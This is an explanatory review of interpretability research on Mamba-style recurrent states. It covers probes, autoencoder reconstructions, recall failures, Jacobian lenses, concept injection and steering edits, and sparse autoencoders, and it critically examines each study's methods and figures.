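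The transplant shifted the difference between the logits towards the other history's answer in all 384 pairs, by 1.811 on average. This multiplies the odds in favour of that answer by about 6.1. A model that had favoured its original answer by 100 to 1 would still favour it by about 16 to 1, so a shift of this size may often leave the answer unchanged. The shift was 2.275 with no exchanges in between and 1.587 after 24. Replacing the state in only the last six recurrent layers gave nearly the same average shift, 1.756. Replacing the convolution state as well made no difference.

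The VERIFY rule was the hardest of the three to decode, yet the matrices consistently affected how the model applied it. Both results can be true because the classifier received only a tiny, crude sample of the state, while the later layers had access to all of it.

In a similar test on Granite, the transplant shifted the difference by 7.47, or by 9.56 when it included the convolution state. These snapshots came after the command, so the recent inputs in the convolution state included the command's tokens, which the lower layers had already processed in light of the rule. This may be why the convolution state mattered for Granite and not for Qwen.

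### States that look nearly identical

Wagh and Singh (2026), in *Lost in State Space*, reached a much more pessimistic result when they tested whether a Mamba of 130 million parameters produces useful summaries of sentences without further training. Most of their methods do not test what the state contains, because they read the model's outputs, which have already passed through a query and other processing. One took the output at the end of each block of 32 tokens, and another averaged the outputs at all tokens. Only one method used the recurrent state itself, and it replaced the 16 numbers that this version of Mamba stores for each channel with their average.

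They trained a small network on each type of summary for several tasks. SST-2 asks whether a text from a film review is positive or negative, CoLA whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable, and MRPC whether two sentences mean the same. The score for CoLA is a correlation that is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for a constant answer. RoBERTa, a transformer of similar size, serves as a reference:

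| Source of the summary | SST-2 | CoLA | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs at the ends of blocks | 80.5% | 0.246 | 73.0% |
| Average of all outputs | 84.4% | 0.253 | 71.4% |
| Final recurrent state, averaged | 79.0% | 0.000 | 69.9% |
| RoBERTa, average of all outputs | 87.7% | 0.475 | 76.6% |

The outputs at block ends had no consistent advantage over a plain average. On a fourth benchmark, with longer film reviews, the plain average reached 87.2%, while a linear classifier on the block summaries reached 73.7%. On the fifth, which compares sentence meanings without any training, the block outputs did best among the Mamba methods but far worse than RoBERTa.

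The score of zero on CoLA is the result relevant to recurrent states. The classifier gave the same answer for all 1,043 test sentences. Wagh and Singh attribute this to the state vectors pointing in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9999, where 1 means exactly the same direction. In their view, the classifier had nothing to learn from because its input was almost constant.

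Their own SST-2 result contradicts this explanation. The test's two classes are about equally common, so a constant input would give about 50% accuracy, not the reported 79.0%.

Vectors can point in nearly the same direction and still differ in a useful way. For example, the states (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9998 because they share the same large first number. Subtracting their average, (100, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which are opposites. Fu and colleagues standardised each number across the training examples, which removes a component that all texts share. Wagh and Singh's network instead rescaled each vector separately, which leaves the shared component in place.

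Averaging the 16 numbers of each channel can also destroy information. For example, the pairs (3, −3) and (5, −5) both average 0, but a read that uses only the first number returns 3 for one and 5 for the other. Mamba reads its state with weights that depend on the current token, so it can distinguish states that have the same average.

The CoLA result is therefore weak evidence of how much grammatical information the full state holds, but it shows that a researcher can lose the signal by treating a recurrent state like an ordinary sentence vector.

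### Rebuilding the text

A decoder that reconstructs the whole input from a state can show what the state has lost without a separate question for each item. In *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, Hossain, Logan and colleagues built such decoders for Mamba models with 130 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In an autoencoder, an encoder compresses an input and a decoder reconstructs it. Their encoder was a pretrained Mamba with fixed weights, which read passages of 4 to 256 tokens. The decoder was a second copy of the same model, which they trained to write out the passage starting from the encoder's final recurrent state and convolution state. They trained a separate decoder for each passage length.

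With the smallest model, the overlap between the original and the reconstruction was 98.6 out of 100 for passages of 4 tokens, 85.0 for 128 tokens and 66.6 for 256 tokens.

For individual tokens they used an omission rate:

omission rate = 1 − (occurrences in reconstructions) / (occurrences in originals)

If "42" appears 100 times in the originals and 80 times in the reconstructions, its omission rate is 20%. The measure ignores position, so a "42" in the wrong place still counts as kept.

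In news articles, numbers had the highest omission rate of any part of speech, 50.8% with the smallest model and 22.7% with the largest. Numbers typically had two or three characters, and wrong ones typically had two characters wrong. Among names, those of organisations had the highest omission rates, 35.8% and 12.3% for the same two models.

The type of text also mattered. With the smallest model and passages of 256 tokens, the overlap was:

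| Text | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Web pages | 69.7 |
| Tweets in Standard American English | 65.3 |
| Equivalent tweets in African American Vernacular English | 59.7 |
| Mathematics problems | 41.6 |
| Random numbers | 0.5 |

Hossain and colleagues suggest that Mamba tends to forget tokens that were rare in its training data. In a sample of that data, each distinct number appeared 14 times on average, while each distinct determiner, such as "the" or "this", appeared about 16,000 times. Determiners had the lowest omission rate.

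Omission rates may also differ by token type because the decoder is itself a language model. It can often guess a missing "the" from the surrounding words, but it can't guess a phone number. Suppose a state loses 20% of all tokens regardless of type. If the decoder correctly guesses 90% of the missing determiners and none of the missing numbers, the omission rates would be 2% for determiners and 20% for numbers. Less predictable passages had higher omission rates, which fits this explanation as well as it fits selective forgetting.

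One way to separate the two would be to measure how well a similar decoder fills in missing words from the surrounding text, without access to the state. The more of the difference between numbers and determiners this decoder reproduces, the less of it is left to attribute to the state.

The decoder may also fail to read information that the state does contain. In one test, the input was a single token repeated many times. The decoder identified the right token more than 90% of the time, but when the token was repeated more than four times, it kept generating until the 300-token limit. The state may have lost the count, or the decoder may not have learned when to stop, because such passages are rare in ordinary text.

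The near-total failure on random numbers is also not a matter of capacity. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, 256 tokens take at most about 4,000 bits. The smallest model has 24 layers with 1,536 channels each, and 16 numbers per channel, so its state holds

24 × 1,536 × 16 = 589,824

numbers, or 9.4 million bits at 16 bits each. Either the encoder does not store the numbers in a recoverable form, which its training never required, or the decoder cannot extract them. The decoder had learned only from ordinary text, so the second possibility is a serious one.

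Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that some omissions may be decoder errors, but argue that these errors cannot matter much because their method reproduces earlier findings, such as the decline with length. But a weak decoder would also do worse on longer passages, so this agreement doesn't show that decoder errors are minor. The effect of model size is just as hard to interpret, because a larger encoder always came with a larger decoder. At two of the lengths, the model with 790 million parameters did better than the one with 1.4 billion.

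The paper's evidence on position is unclear. Its text reports that the decoder omits tokens from the beginning of a passage up to six times as often as tokens from the end, which would mean the state favours recent content. But a caption for the same data states that later positions have more errors. A left-to-right decoder could produce this second pattern by itself, because one mistake makes the next more likely.

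### Failure to recall with room to spare

When a model gives a wrong answer about its context, the information may never have entered the state, may have faded, or may still be there in a form the model fails to read. Yarden and colleagues tried to distinguish these cases in the phone-book experiments covered earlier. Two Mamba-2 models found a person's number much more often when the word "target" marked the right entry.

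In one experiment, Yarden and colleagues replaced the phone numbers with 20 professions and trained linear probes to identify the target's profession from the state. Each probe received all 1,048,576 numbers in one layer's state and had about 21 million weights. With the marker, the probes were more accurate and could identify the profession from much earlier layers. The researchers conclude that the unmarked version fails because the model stores the target's entry poorly, not because it can't read the entry at the end.

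The probes could not have guessed the profession from context, because each entry's profession was random. Without information from the state, even a probe with millions of weights would be right only 5% of the time on new phone books.

The linear probes could, however, have missed a profession that the state stored. Suppose the state stores "Jane Doe: lawyer" and "John Roe: doctor" equally well, and the target is Jane Doe. The model could find the answer with a query that depends on her name. A linear probe uses the same weights for every name, so it can detect both professions but cannot choose between them. Lower accuracy may therefore mean only that the state does not indicate which person is the target.

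Interventions on the gates provide stronger evidence. Yarden and colleagues multiplied the gates at the ten digits of the target's phone number by a constant to make the models write these digits to the state more or less strongly. With a large factor, the models answered almost perfectly without the marker, while a factor below 1 sharply reduced accuracy. Swapping gates between the two versions also worked in reverse, as using the unmarked version's gates on the marked version reduced accuracy to the unmarked level.

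So the models can find and read the number when they have written it strongly enough. But the intervention creates a different state from the one in the failed run, so it doesn't show whether the weakly written number could still be recovered from the original state, for instance by someone who knew the key the model had stored it under.

### Failure to forget

A model can also fail to recall something because its state has kept too much. *Stuffed Mamba* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether Mamba-2 models trained on texts of 8,000 tokens could repeat a five-digit number hidden in a long text. All but the smallest model were nearly perfect up to 8,000 tokens, but did poorly or failed completely beyond 16,000. They failed even when the number was close to the end of the text, where it should have been easiest to recall if the problem were old content fading.

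Chen and colleagues blame interference from earlier tokens. They calculated how much of the first token's write survives by multiplying the decay factors of all later tokens. Among the first eight heads in one layer, three kept more than 99.7% of it after 8,000 tokens. Writes from thousands of tokens therefore pile up in a matrix with only 128 key dimensions.

To test this, they made the models forget more without retraining them. One method multiplies each decay factor by 0.9999 and weakens all writes by a quarter. The extra decay seems tiny, but over 8,192 tokens it reduces a write to 44% of what would otherwise remain, and over 32,768 tokens to 4%. The second method removes everything older than a chosen number of tokens, w:

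S_recent = Sₜ − (αₜ₋w₊₁ ⋯ αₜ) Sₜ₋w

Suppose a state is a single number that was 10 a thousand tokens ago and is now 12, and 95% of the old value remains. The old content accounts for 9.5 of the 12, so the last thousand tokens contributed 2.5. Both methods improved predictions on texts longer than those in training, although the first made predictions worse on short texts.

Within one layer, the subtraction adds no information about the recent tokens, so anything it makes readable was already in the state. This argument is weaker for the full model, because the researchers applied the subtraction throughout the text, which changed each layer's outputs and therefore what the layers above wrote to their states.

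Chen and colleagues also traced how the problem develops by testing a model at several stages of training on 512-token sequences. Early in training, it could still retrieve numbers from texts longer than 512 tokens. With more training, it got better on short texts and worse on long ones. They argue that the state was large enough to hold everything in such short texts, so the model never had to learn to forget. Models trained on longer texts did learn to forget, and the training length needed grew in proportion to the size of the state.

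After further training on longer texts, a model with 370 million parameters could retrieve the number almost perfectly from a text of 256,000 tokens, so the earlier failure did not come from a fixed limit of its state. But this task requires remembering only five digits among repetitive filler. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) reports that when a model must remember many separate facts, its state has to grow in proportion to how many there are.

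Chen and colleagues did not train a decoder on the overfilled states, so it is unknown whether a decoder could find the number when the model fails.

A decoder trained on snapshots from short texts could also fail on states from longer texts, even if those states contained the answer. When a text exceeds the model's training length, the mean and variance of the numbers in some heads change sharply, mostly because of a few extreme channels.

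### More than one place to look

A probe can also find a signal in a place where the model doesn't do the relevant computation, as in the heads of Mamba-2. In many of these heads, the gate opens unusually wide at boundary tokens, such as newlines and the marker at the start of a text. Researchers call this a state sink, after a similar effect in transformers.

The first version of *Detection vs. Execution* (Jiang, 2026), a study of this effect, used a simple probe that labels a head as a specialist if its gate responds strongly to only one type of boundary token. The probe selected about 5% of the heads in a 2.7-billion-parameter model. Jiang concluded that these heads carry out the computation, while a much larger group, which the probe misses, responds to two types of boundary token and mainly detects them.

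The revised version, *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (Jiang and Zhang, 2026), no longer claims such a division of labour. The specialist heads do matter. Silencing them made the model fail all 30 trials of a test that hides an item in a text of 1,024 tokens, where success meant giving the correct answer a high enough probability. Silencing a random set of the same size caused no failures. But a set chosen by the overall strength of the heads' gate activity shared only 13 of 254 heads with the specialists, and silencing it harmed predictions after the start of a text at least as much as silencing the specialists did.

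The shared heads do not explain this. Jiang and Zhang removed them from both sets, and in every comparison at least one of the reduced sets still had a clear effect. The probe had found one group of important heads, but not the only one.

They also tested whether the heads are important because of the gate activity that the probe measures. Removing the token's influence on the gates of the specialist heads changed the loss by at most 0.16, while silencing the outputs of the same heads raised it by 1.5 to 7.3. A rise of 7.3 cuts the probability of the correct token by a factor of about 1,500 on a geometric average, and a rise of 0.16 cuts it by 15%. The heads matter for these predictions, but the gate activity used to identify them contributes little.

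This does not conflict with the large effect of gates in the phone-book experiments. Yarden and colleagues changed the gates of all heads at the ten tokens that contained the answer, whereas Jiang and Zhang changed a small group of heads that stood out at boundary tokens and measured the effect on other predictions.

The study concerns gates and head outputs, and its probe does not read the state's contents. But the same caution applies to the 32 numbers from which Fu and colleagues could often identify a person's condition. A random sample of 8,192 numbers worked about as well, so the information was not confined to those 32. Erasing them might leave enough information elsewhere for another classifier, or the model itself, to use.

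## Can a state be read out in words?

A lens can reveal a word nobody was looking for, unlike the classifiers in the previous section. The first lenses read the residual stream, so a lens for a recurrent state needs a map from the state into the residual stream's format. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (Wenlong Wang and Fergal Reid, Fin AI Research, September 2026) presents such a map for three generations of Mamba. Its method extends the newest of three lenses for the residual stream.

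### Three lenses for the residual stream

A language model ends with a fixed step, the unembedding, which compares the last residual vector with one vector for each word in the vocabulary and gives each word a logit. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, write lenses in a common form that reuses this step:

softmax(W_U norm(L h + b))

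Here h is the activation at some layer, W_U is the unembedding matrix, and norm is the rescaling that the model applies just before unembedding. The matrix L and the vector b translate the activation into the last layer's format, and each lens obtains them differently.

The logit lens, which a writer known as nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, skips the translation by setting L to the identity matrix and b to zero. The result is the prediction the model would make if it stopped at that layer. This works fairly well in late layers, because each layer only adds to the residual stream, but in early layers it often returns meaningless fragments.

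The tuned lens (Belrose and colleagues, 2023) learns L and b for each layer. Training minimises the KL divergence between the lens's prediction and the model's final prediction, so it needs no human labels. But it also rewards the lens for guessing the final answer from indirect signs. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question that requires identifying Mars before answering "red". The tuned lens showed "red" from about 38% of the way through the model, and this crowded out "Mars".

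Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens to recover such intermediate steps. Anthropic released their work on 6 July 2026, with a summary titled *A global workspace in language models*. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. It lists how much each number in the last layer's activation changes when each number in h changes slightly. The lens sets b to zero and uses the average

L = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂hₜ

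over 1,000 texts, over positions t in each text, and over the current and later positions t′. The top words in its ranking are those that the activation would, on average across contexts, make the model more likely to say now or later.

Because the lens averages derivatives across texts, it misses effects that cancel out. Suppose a certain final number rises by 3 per unit of some entry of h in one text and by 1 in another. The average is 2, so the lens includes the entry's effect. If the derivatives are 3 and −3, the average is 0 and the lens leaves the effect out, although the entry matters in both texts. Gurnee and colleagues want the lens to keep only effects that hold across contexts, but this may leave out a great deal in some layers. Wang and Reid compared exact Jacobians from 200 positions in Mamba-2's residual stream and found that the average cosine similarity between two positions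 was 0.033 in the first layer and 0.537 in layer 56.

A derivative also describes only small changes, but the lens multiplies the entire activation by it. If the later layers squared a number, the derivative at 3 would be 6, so the lens would compute 6 × 3 = 18 instead of 9. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) analyse the lens as this kind of linear approximation. They conclude that its readout mostly reflects a few concepts relevant to the next stretch of text.

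Despite this, the Jacobian lens worked well on Anthropic's Claude models. Gurnee and colleagues tested it on six sets of prompts that each require a known intermediate concept, and it recovered these concepts better than the other two lenses in every set. It was the worst of the three at predicting the next word, but the other lenses are closer to doing that by design. Edits suggested that the model uses what the lens finds. After "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", swapping the lens's direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Such swaps gave the answer for the new concept in 54% of 50 prompts on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

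The lens can only identify concepts that correspond to a single token in the vocabulary. It also returns an unstructured list, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" may all appear without any indication of how they are related.

### From a state to a list of words

Paulo and colleagues had already tried the tuned lens on the residual streams of Mamba and RWKV in 2024. Wang and Reid were after the recurrent state itself. Their procedure for one layer is:

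1. Run the model on 1,000 texts from Wikipedia, each cut to 128 tokens, and take the layer's state after each token. Leave out the first 16 tokens and the last one.
2. Flatten each state into one long vector s.
3. Compute the derivative of Z with respect to s, where Z is the sum of the last layer's activations at the current and later tokens.
4. Average these derivatives over all positions and texts. The result is a matrix J with one column for each number in the state and one row for each number in the residual stream, which makes 2,560 rows for Mamba-2.
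5. To read a new snapshot, flatten it, multiply it by J, apply the model's own final normalisation and unembedding, and sort the vocabulary by score.

The first four steps are needed only once per model. The last layer is the target, so Mamba-2 has 63 state lenses for its 64 layers.

The average only makes sense if each entry of the state plays a similar role in different texts. In Mamba-1 and Mamba-2, the learned projections that produce keys and values are fixed, which gives the entries some consistency. Mamba-3's rotations change the entries' roles from token to token, so Wang and Reid express its state relative to the current token's rotation before averaging.

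What a layer reads from its state depends on the current query, but J averages over the queries of many texts. A value whose key matches only unusual queries may therefore contribute little to the list of words, even if the model could retrieve it perfectly.

Wang and Reid made two versions of the lens. A number in the state can affect the layer's output at the current token, and it can also survive into the next state and affect the output there. The full-path version counts both effects. It works backwards from the end of the text:

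gₜ = rₜ + gₜ₊₁ Aₜ₊₁

where rₜ is the effect through the current output, Aₜ₊₁ describes how the state carries over to the next token, and gₜ is the total effect. The readout-only version stops at rₜ.

Suppose a single number in the state would contribute 1 at each read if it did not decay, and two more tokens are still to come. With a decay factor of 0.9, its full-path effect is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. With a factor of 0.1, it is 1 + 0.1 + 0.01 = 1.11. The readout-only version gives 1 in both cases, so only the full-path lens gives more weight to content that will last.

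### How well the state lens recovers unspoken concepts

Wang and Reid tested the lenses on the six kinds of task from the Claude study, with 55 to 107 prompts for each kind. The tasks include questions that need two facts ("multihop"), arithmetic with several operations, and couplets where the model has to plan a rhyme. Wang and Reid knew each prompt's intermediate concept in advance and recorded its best rank in any layer.

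The score is the area under a curve that shows, for each k from 1 to 100, the share of concepts ranked k or better. The curve uses a logarithmic scale for k, and the area is 1 if every concept ranks first. A lens scores about 0.5 if it ranks every concept tenth, or if it ranks half of them first and the rest worse than 100th. The scores are therefore not accuracies, and they don't measure whether the model answers correctly.

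The results for Mamba-2, with the full-path state lens, were:

| Task | Residual, Jacobian lens | Residual, logit lens | State | State and residual | Scrambled state | Scrambled state and residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multihop | 0.475 | 0.379 | 0.557 | 0.679 | 0.021 | 0.431 |
| Multilingual | 0.362 | 0.449 | 0.615 | 0.647 | 0.056 | 0.312 |
| Arithmetic | 0.460 | 0.647 | 0.795 | 0.807 | 0.164 | 0.515 |
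| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.049 | 0.101 | 0.114 | 0.049 | 0.092 |
| Association | 0.058 | 0.027 | 0.237 | 0.231 | 0.022 | 0.117 |
| Typo correction | 0.303 | 0.292 | 0.706 | 0.714 | 0.040 | 0.350 |

The combined readout scales the two mapped vectors to length 1 and adds them. For the controls, Wang and Reid shuffled the entries of the state before applying the map.

The state scored higher than the residual stream on every task. On arithmetic, however, the Jacobian lens reads Mamba-2's residual stream poorly compared with the logit lens, which scored 0.647, and the tuned lens, which scored 0.666. The state's lead is 0.335 over the Jacobian lens readout of the residual stream, but only 0.129 over the tuned lens readout.

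The best baseline for the state's score is the control that scrambles only the state. On multihop questions, the control scored 0.021 and the unscrambled state scored 0.557, so nearly all of the state's score depends on its values being in the right places. On poetry, the control scored 0.049, about half the state's 0.101, and there is little evidence that the state reveals the planned rhyme. The control scored 0.164 on arithmetic, perhaps because few numbers are plausible answers and the right one could turn up in any of 63 layers.

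The last column is much higher because it includes the real residual readout. On four of the six tasks, adding a scrambled state to the residual readout improved the score, although the scrambled state contains nothing usable. On poetry, that improvement accounts for 0.063 of the 0.085 that the real state added. On multihop questions, the scrambled state lowered the score, so the improvement from 0.475 to 0.679 must come from the real state's content.

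The other models gave similar results. The better of the two state lenses beat the residual Jacobian lens on five of six tasks for Mamba-1, five for one version of Mamba-3 and four for another. Adding the mapped vectors without rescaling them beat the residual lens on at least five tasks in every Mamba model. In all three generations, concepts from the multihop, multilingual and arithmetic tasks reached their best rank at an earlier layer in the state than in the residual stream.

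Most of the readable concepts lie outside the directions to which the lenses respond most strongly. In the middle layers of Mamba-2, 16 directions that the two lenses share account for 55% of the residual lens's total squared size and 66% of the state lens's. A combined readout scored 0.233 on multihop questions when restricted to 16 such directions in each layer, and 0.643 when those directions were removed.

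### What stays readable as the text goes on

One of the multihop prompts is "The US state where the Space Needle is located shares its northern border with", which Mamba-2 correctly continues with Canada. The Space Needle is a tower in Seattle, and the prompt never names the city. Both lenses recover "Seattle" at the end of the word "Needle". The state lens then ranks it first in layer 28 at every token up to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, "Seattle" drops out of the top 100 in every layer while the model processes "its northern border", then returns to first place at the last token, in a later layer.

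The residual stream starts anew at each token, so it can easily lack a concept that the state still carries. But the state may contain only "Space Needle", which the lens would translate into "Seattle" if that content generally makes the model more likely to name the city. The example doesn't show whether the model worked out the city once and stored it.

A question about emeralds shows the opposite pattern. The model has to give the number of the month whose birthstone is emerald, which is May. "May" becomes prominent in the residual stream near the end of the prompt, but it never reaches the state lens's top 100. Mamba-2 still correctly answers 5. It may have stored only the gemstone and worked out the month at the end, or stored the month in a form the lens cannot read. Wang and Reid selected both examples by hand and don't report how common each pattern is.

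They therefore also gave the models lists of 80 words, such as countries, first names, surnames and cities. At each comma, they counted how many of the words so far were among the lens's top five in at least one layer. The table gives averages over the last quarter of the lists:

| Model | Where the lens was applied | Words found |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1, 2.8 billion parameters | state | 7.5 |
| Mamba-2, 2.7 billion | state | 6.7 |
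| Mamba-3, 1.5 billion | state | 5.9 |
| Nemotron 3.5, a hybrid with 30 billion | state | 3.1 |
| Pythia, a transformer with 2.8 billion | residual stream | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | residual stream | 0.7 |

These counts depend heavily on how many layers the lens covers. With a small selection of layers, Mamba-1's count was 0.3 instead of 7.5, and with 23 layers Mamba-2's was 3.1 instead of 6.7. Mamba-3 and Nemotron have lenses for only 23 states each, so the ranking of the models may mean little. The counts also depend on the counting method. When Wang and Reid approximated the mapped state as a sum of up to 25 word directions, they found 18.7 words for Mamba-1 and 18.6 for Mamba-2.

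These numbers don't measure how many words the model could repeat, because it was never asked to repeat them. The low counts for Pythia and Qwen3.6-27B, which come from an earlier study, don't mean that these models had lost the words. Their attention layers can still look up earlier tokens in the KV cache, which the lens does not cover.

### Putting a word into the state

In the earlier study, *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), Wang and Reid accepted a lens readout as valid only if the expected word ranked far above chance and edits along the word's direction changed the model's behaviour. The state lens also supplies a direction for each word, along which a small change to the state raises that word's score fastest.

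Wang and Reid began with the simplest edit, which adds a word's direction to the state. The prompt told the model that a researcher might have injected a word and asked whether it detected one. They also wrote the beginning of the answer, which already said yes and broke off just before the word. The injection was strong, eight times the average size of the activation in each edited layer. They counted a success if the injected word was the model's top prediction:

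| Model | Injected into the state | Injected into the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 | 93 of 99 | 0 of 99 |
| Mamba-3 | 49 of 101 | 6 of 101 |
| Mamba-2 | 4 of 99 | 0 of 99 |
| Mamba-1 | 0 of 99 | 0 of 99 |

On Nemotron, injecting "lightning" moved the word from rank 25,338 to rank 1, so content placed in a state can apparently reach the output in some models. The experiment doesn't show that the model detected the injection, since the prepared answer already said that it had. It also doesn't rule out that the injection made the word more likely everywhere, because Wang and Reid recorded only one predicted token per trial. In the corresponding test on Claude, Gurnee and colleagues checked that injecting "lightning" did not make the word appear earlier in the answer.

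### Replacing one word with another

A harder test replaces a concept that the model is already using. Let a be the direction for the old word and b the direction for the new one, both of length 1. Wang and Reid compared two edits of the state or residual vector x. Coordinate exchange, the method from the Claude study, swaps the amounts of a and b in x. Their own method, sign-guarded steering, computes

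x_new = x + |x · a| (b − a)

Suppose a and b are at right angles and x contains 3 units of a and 1 of b. Exchange gives 1 and 3, and steering gives 0 and 4, so both favour the new word. Now suppose x contains −3 units of a and 1 of b. Exchange gives 1 and −3, which favours the old word. Steering gives −6 and 4, because the absolute value makes it push towards the new word whatever the sign.

In one task the model names a member of a category. Asked for a country, Mamba-1 would say "Canada", and the edit tries to make it say "Brazil". An edit succeeds if the new word, which starts outside the top ten, enters the top five. Wang and Reid applied the edits to the middle half of the layers at every token of the prompt, either in the state alone or in the state and residual stream together:

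| Model | Trials | Steering, state only | Steering, both | Exchange, state only | Exchange, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | 446 | 290 | 426 | 31 | 85 |
| Mamba-2 | 335 | 258 | 333 | 1 | 114 |
| Mamba-3 | 728 | 662 | 677 | 7 | 207 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 621 | 489 | 621 | 0 | 130 |

On Mamba-2, editing both places worked in 333 of 335 trials, and editing the state alone still worked in 258 trials. Random state edits of the same size never worked on Mamba-1 or Mamba-2 and worked in at most 17 trials on the other models.

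Steering often makes larger changes than exchange, so the table doesn't show that steering is more effective at equal strength. The direction of steering clearly matters, since reversing it on Mamba-2 produced no successes. At a much smaller fixed strength, steering the state improved the new word's rank in 332 of 335 trials but put it in the top five in only 49.

### Naming a concept and reasoning with it

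Saying "Brazil" takes less than using Brazil to answer a question. In the two-hop task, the model has to apply a fact to the new concept. If the edit replaces Einstein with Newton in a question about the scientist's first name, the requested answer is "Isaac". The table shows how often the edited models gave the requested answer in 90 trials:

| Model | Original question answered correctly | Steering, state only | Steering, both | Exchange, state only | Exchange, both |
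|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | 20 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Mamba-2 | 25 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Mamba-3 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 49 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 15 |

Each Mamba model gave the requested answer in one trial without any edit, so a score of 1 means the edit had no effect. The 7 successes on Mamba-2 again come from editing both places.

Coordinate exchange mostly failed because it left the model's first token unchanged. Steering failed by making the models say the new concept itself, which happened in 37 of 90 trials on Mamba-2 and in 55 to 74 on the others when both places were edited. All four models answered "Newton" in the Einstein example. A lens direction is defined as one that makes the model more likely to say a word, so a strong push along it may make that word more likely than the answer the concept should lead to. Wang and Reid list this as one of several possible explanations,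 along with damage to the relation in the question. Their data can't show which is right, because they saved only the first token or two of each answer and did not record the probability of the new concept.

The success rate is low partly because the models often fail the original questions. Mamba-2 answered only 25 of the 90 correctly, and a model that lacks a fact can't apply it to a new concept. On those 25, exchange in both places gave the requested answer 5 times (20%), still well below the 70% that Gurnee and colleagues report for Claude Sonnet 4.5, though on different prompts. The three Mamba models have at most 2.8 billion parameters, and Wang and Reid suggest repeating the tests on larger ones.

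Mamba-3 provides the best evidence that a model can reason with an edited state. Steering its state alone produced the requested answer in 16 trials, compared with 1 without an edit. An older version of the edit, which keeps the sign of x · a and uses the readout-only lens, produced it in 19 trials, while edits along random directions produced it in 1. In one trial, the edit replaced "elephant" with "snake", and the requested answer was "tongue". Mamba-3 output "tongue" when the researchers edited only the state and "snake" when they also edited the residual stream.

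How well the lens recovers concepts from a model's state evidently does not predict how well editing that state will work. Mamba-2 had higher recovery scores than Mamba-3 on multihop questions (0.679 versus 0.484 with both readouts combined), yet no edit of its state alone produced more than 2 requested answers out of 90.

Removing content from Mamba-2's state had even less effect. At each token, Wang and Reid deleted up to ten of the most prominent word directions from the state in all 33 middle layers, and all 37 previously correct answers stayed correct. The same kind of deletion in the residual stream left only 22 of the 37 correct, but so did removing ten of the stream's largest coordinates without using the lens.

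These answers therefore do not depend on the deleted directions in those layers. The model may get the same content from the residual stream or the states of other layers, or it may read the state along directions the lens doesn't pick out, such as those that match a particular query.

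## Can a state be separated into meaningful parts?

With a lens, researchers describe a state using words from the model's vocabulary, but a state need not be organised by words. They can instead look for components that recur in many states and work out afterwards what each one means. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder. Researchers developed it for vectors, such as those in the residual stream, so a matrix-valued state needs a different version.

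### More features than dimensions

In this research, a feature is a property of the input, such as whether the text is in French, that a network represents as a direction in its activations. An activation is a sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. Only 128 directions can be at right angles to one another in 128 dimensions, so a network that represents more than 128 features has to let some directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage and colleagues, 2022) called this superposition and demonstrated it in small networks. Overlapping features interfere with one another much as overlapping keys do.

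Two features can even share a single dimension. Suppose a network stores them as

h = f₁ − f₂

where neither feature is ever negative and both are usually zero. If h is 3, the first feature is probably 3 and the second 0. If h is −2, the second is probably 2 and the first 0. This rule fails only when both features are present, as when values of 3 and 2 give h = 1. In their survey of the field, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, report that a simple nonlinear decoder recovers both features almost perfectly if they are rare enough. The best linear decoder explains only half of the variance of each.

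### How a sparse autoencoder works

Nobody has a list of a trained network's features, so researchers estimate them from its activations. A sparse autoencoder turns an activation x into a longer list of numbers z, most of them zero, and then reconstructs x from that list:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z belongs to one learned direction, which this section calls a part, and says how much of that part goes into the reconstruction. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) gives the quantity that training minimises as

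‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of non-zero entries in z)

The first term measures the reconstruction error, and λ sets the penalty for each part used. For example, suppose the parts are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (3, 4). The autoencoder can use 3 of the first part and 4 of the second, or 5 of the third alone. Both reconstructions are exact, but the second has the lower penalty. Some versions have no penalty and keep only the k largest entries of z.

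A good reconstruction does not prove that the parts are real features of the network. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment with autoencoders whose parts had to stay close to their random starting directions. These autoencoders scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Interventions provide better evidence, as they do for probes.

### Parts in the form of a write

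An ordinary sparse autoencoder can process a state if one flattens the matrix into a vector. A head in Qwen3.5-0.8B has a state of 128 by 128 numbers, so each part then also has 16,384 numbers and can be any matrix of that shape. A write is much more restricted. It is an outer product, so all its rows are multiples of a single vector (the matrix has rank 1). With a semicolon between the rows, the matrix

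[2 1; 4 2]

is the outer product of (1, 2) and (2, 1). The matrix

[1 0; 0 1]

is not an outer product and takes at least two writes to produce. An unrestricted part can therefore mix many writes, and nobody can exchange it for a single write of the model.

*WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) restricts every part to an outer product of two vectors, one for the key side and one for the value side. Each part then needs only 128 + 128 = 256 numbers.

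Even with this restriction, a single snapshot does not reveal which writes produced it. Under plain addition, the second matrix above could come from the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1), each stored with itself as the value. The keys (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), used in the same way, give the same matrix. An autoencoder can only look for outer products that help reconstruct many states.

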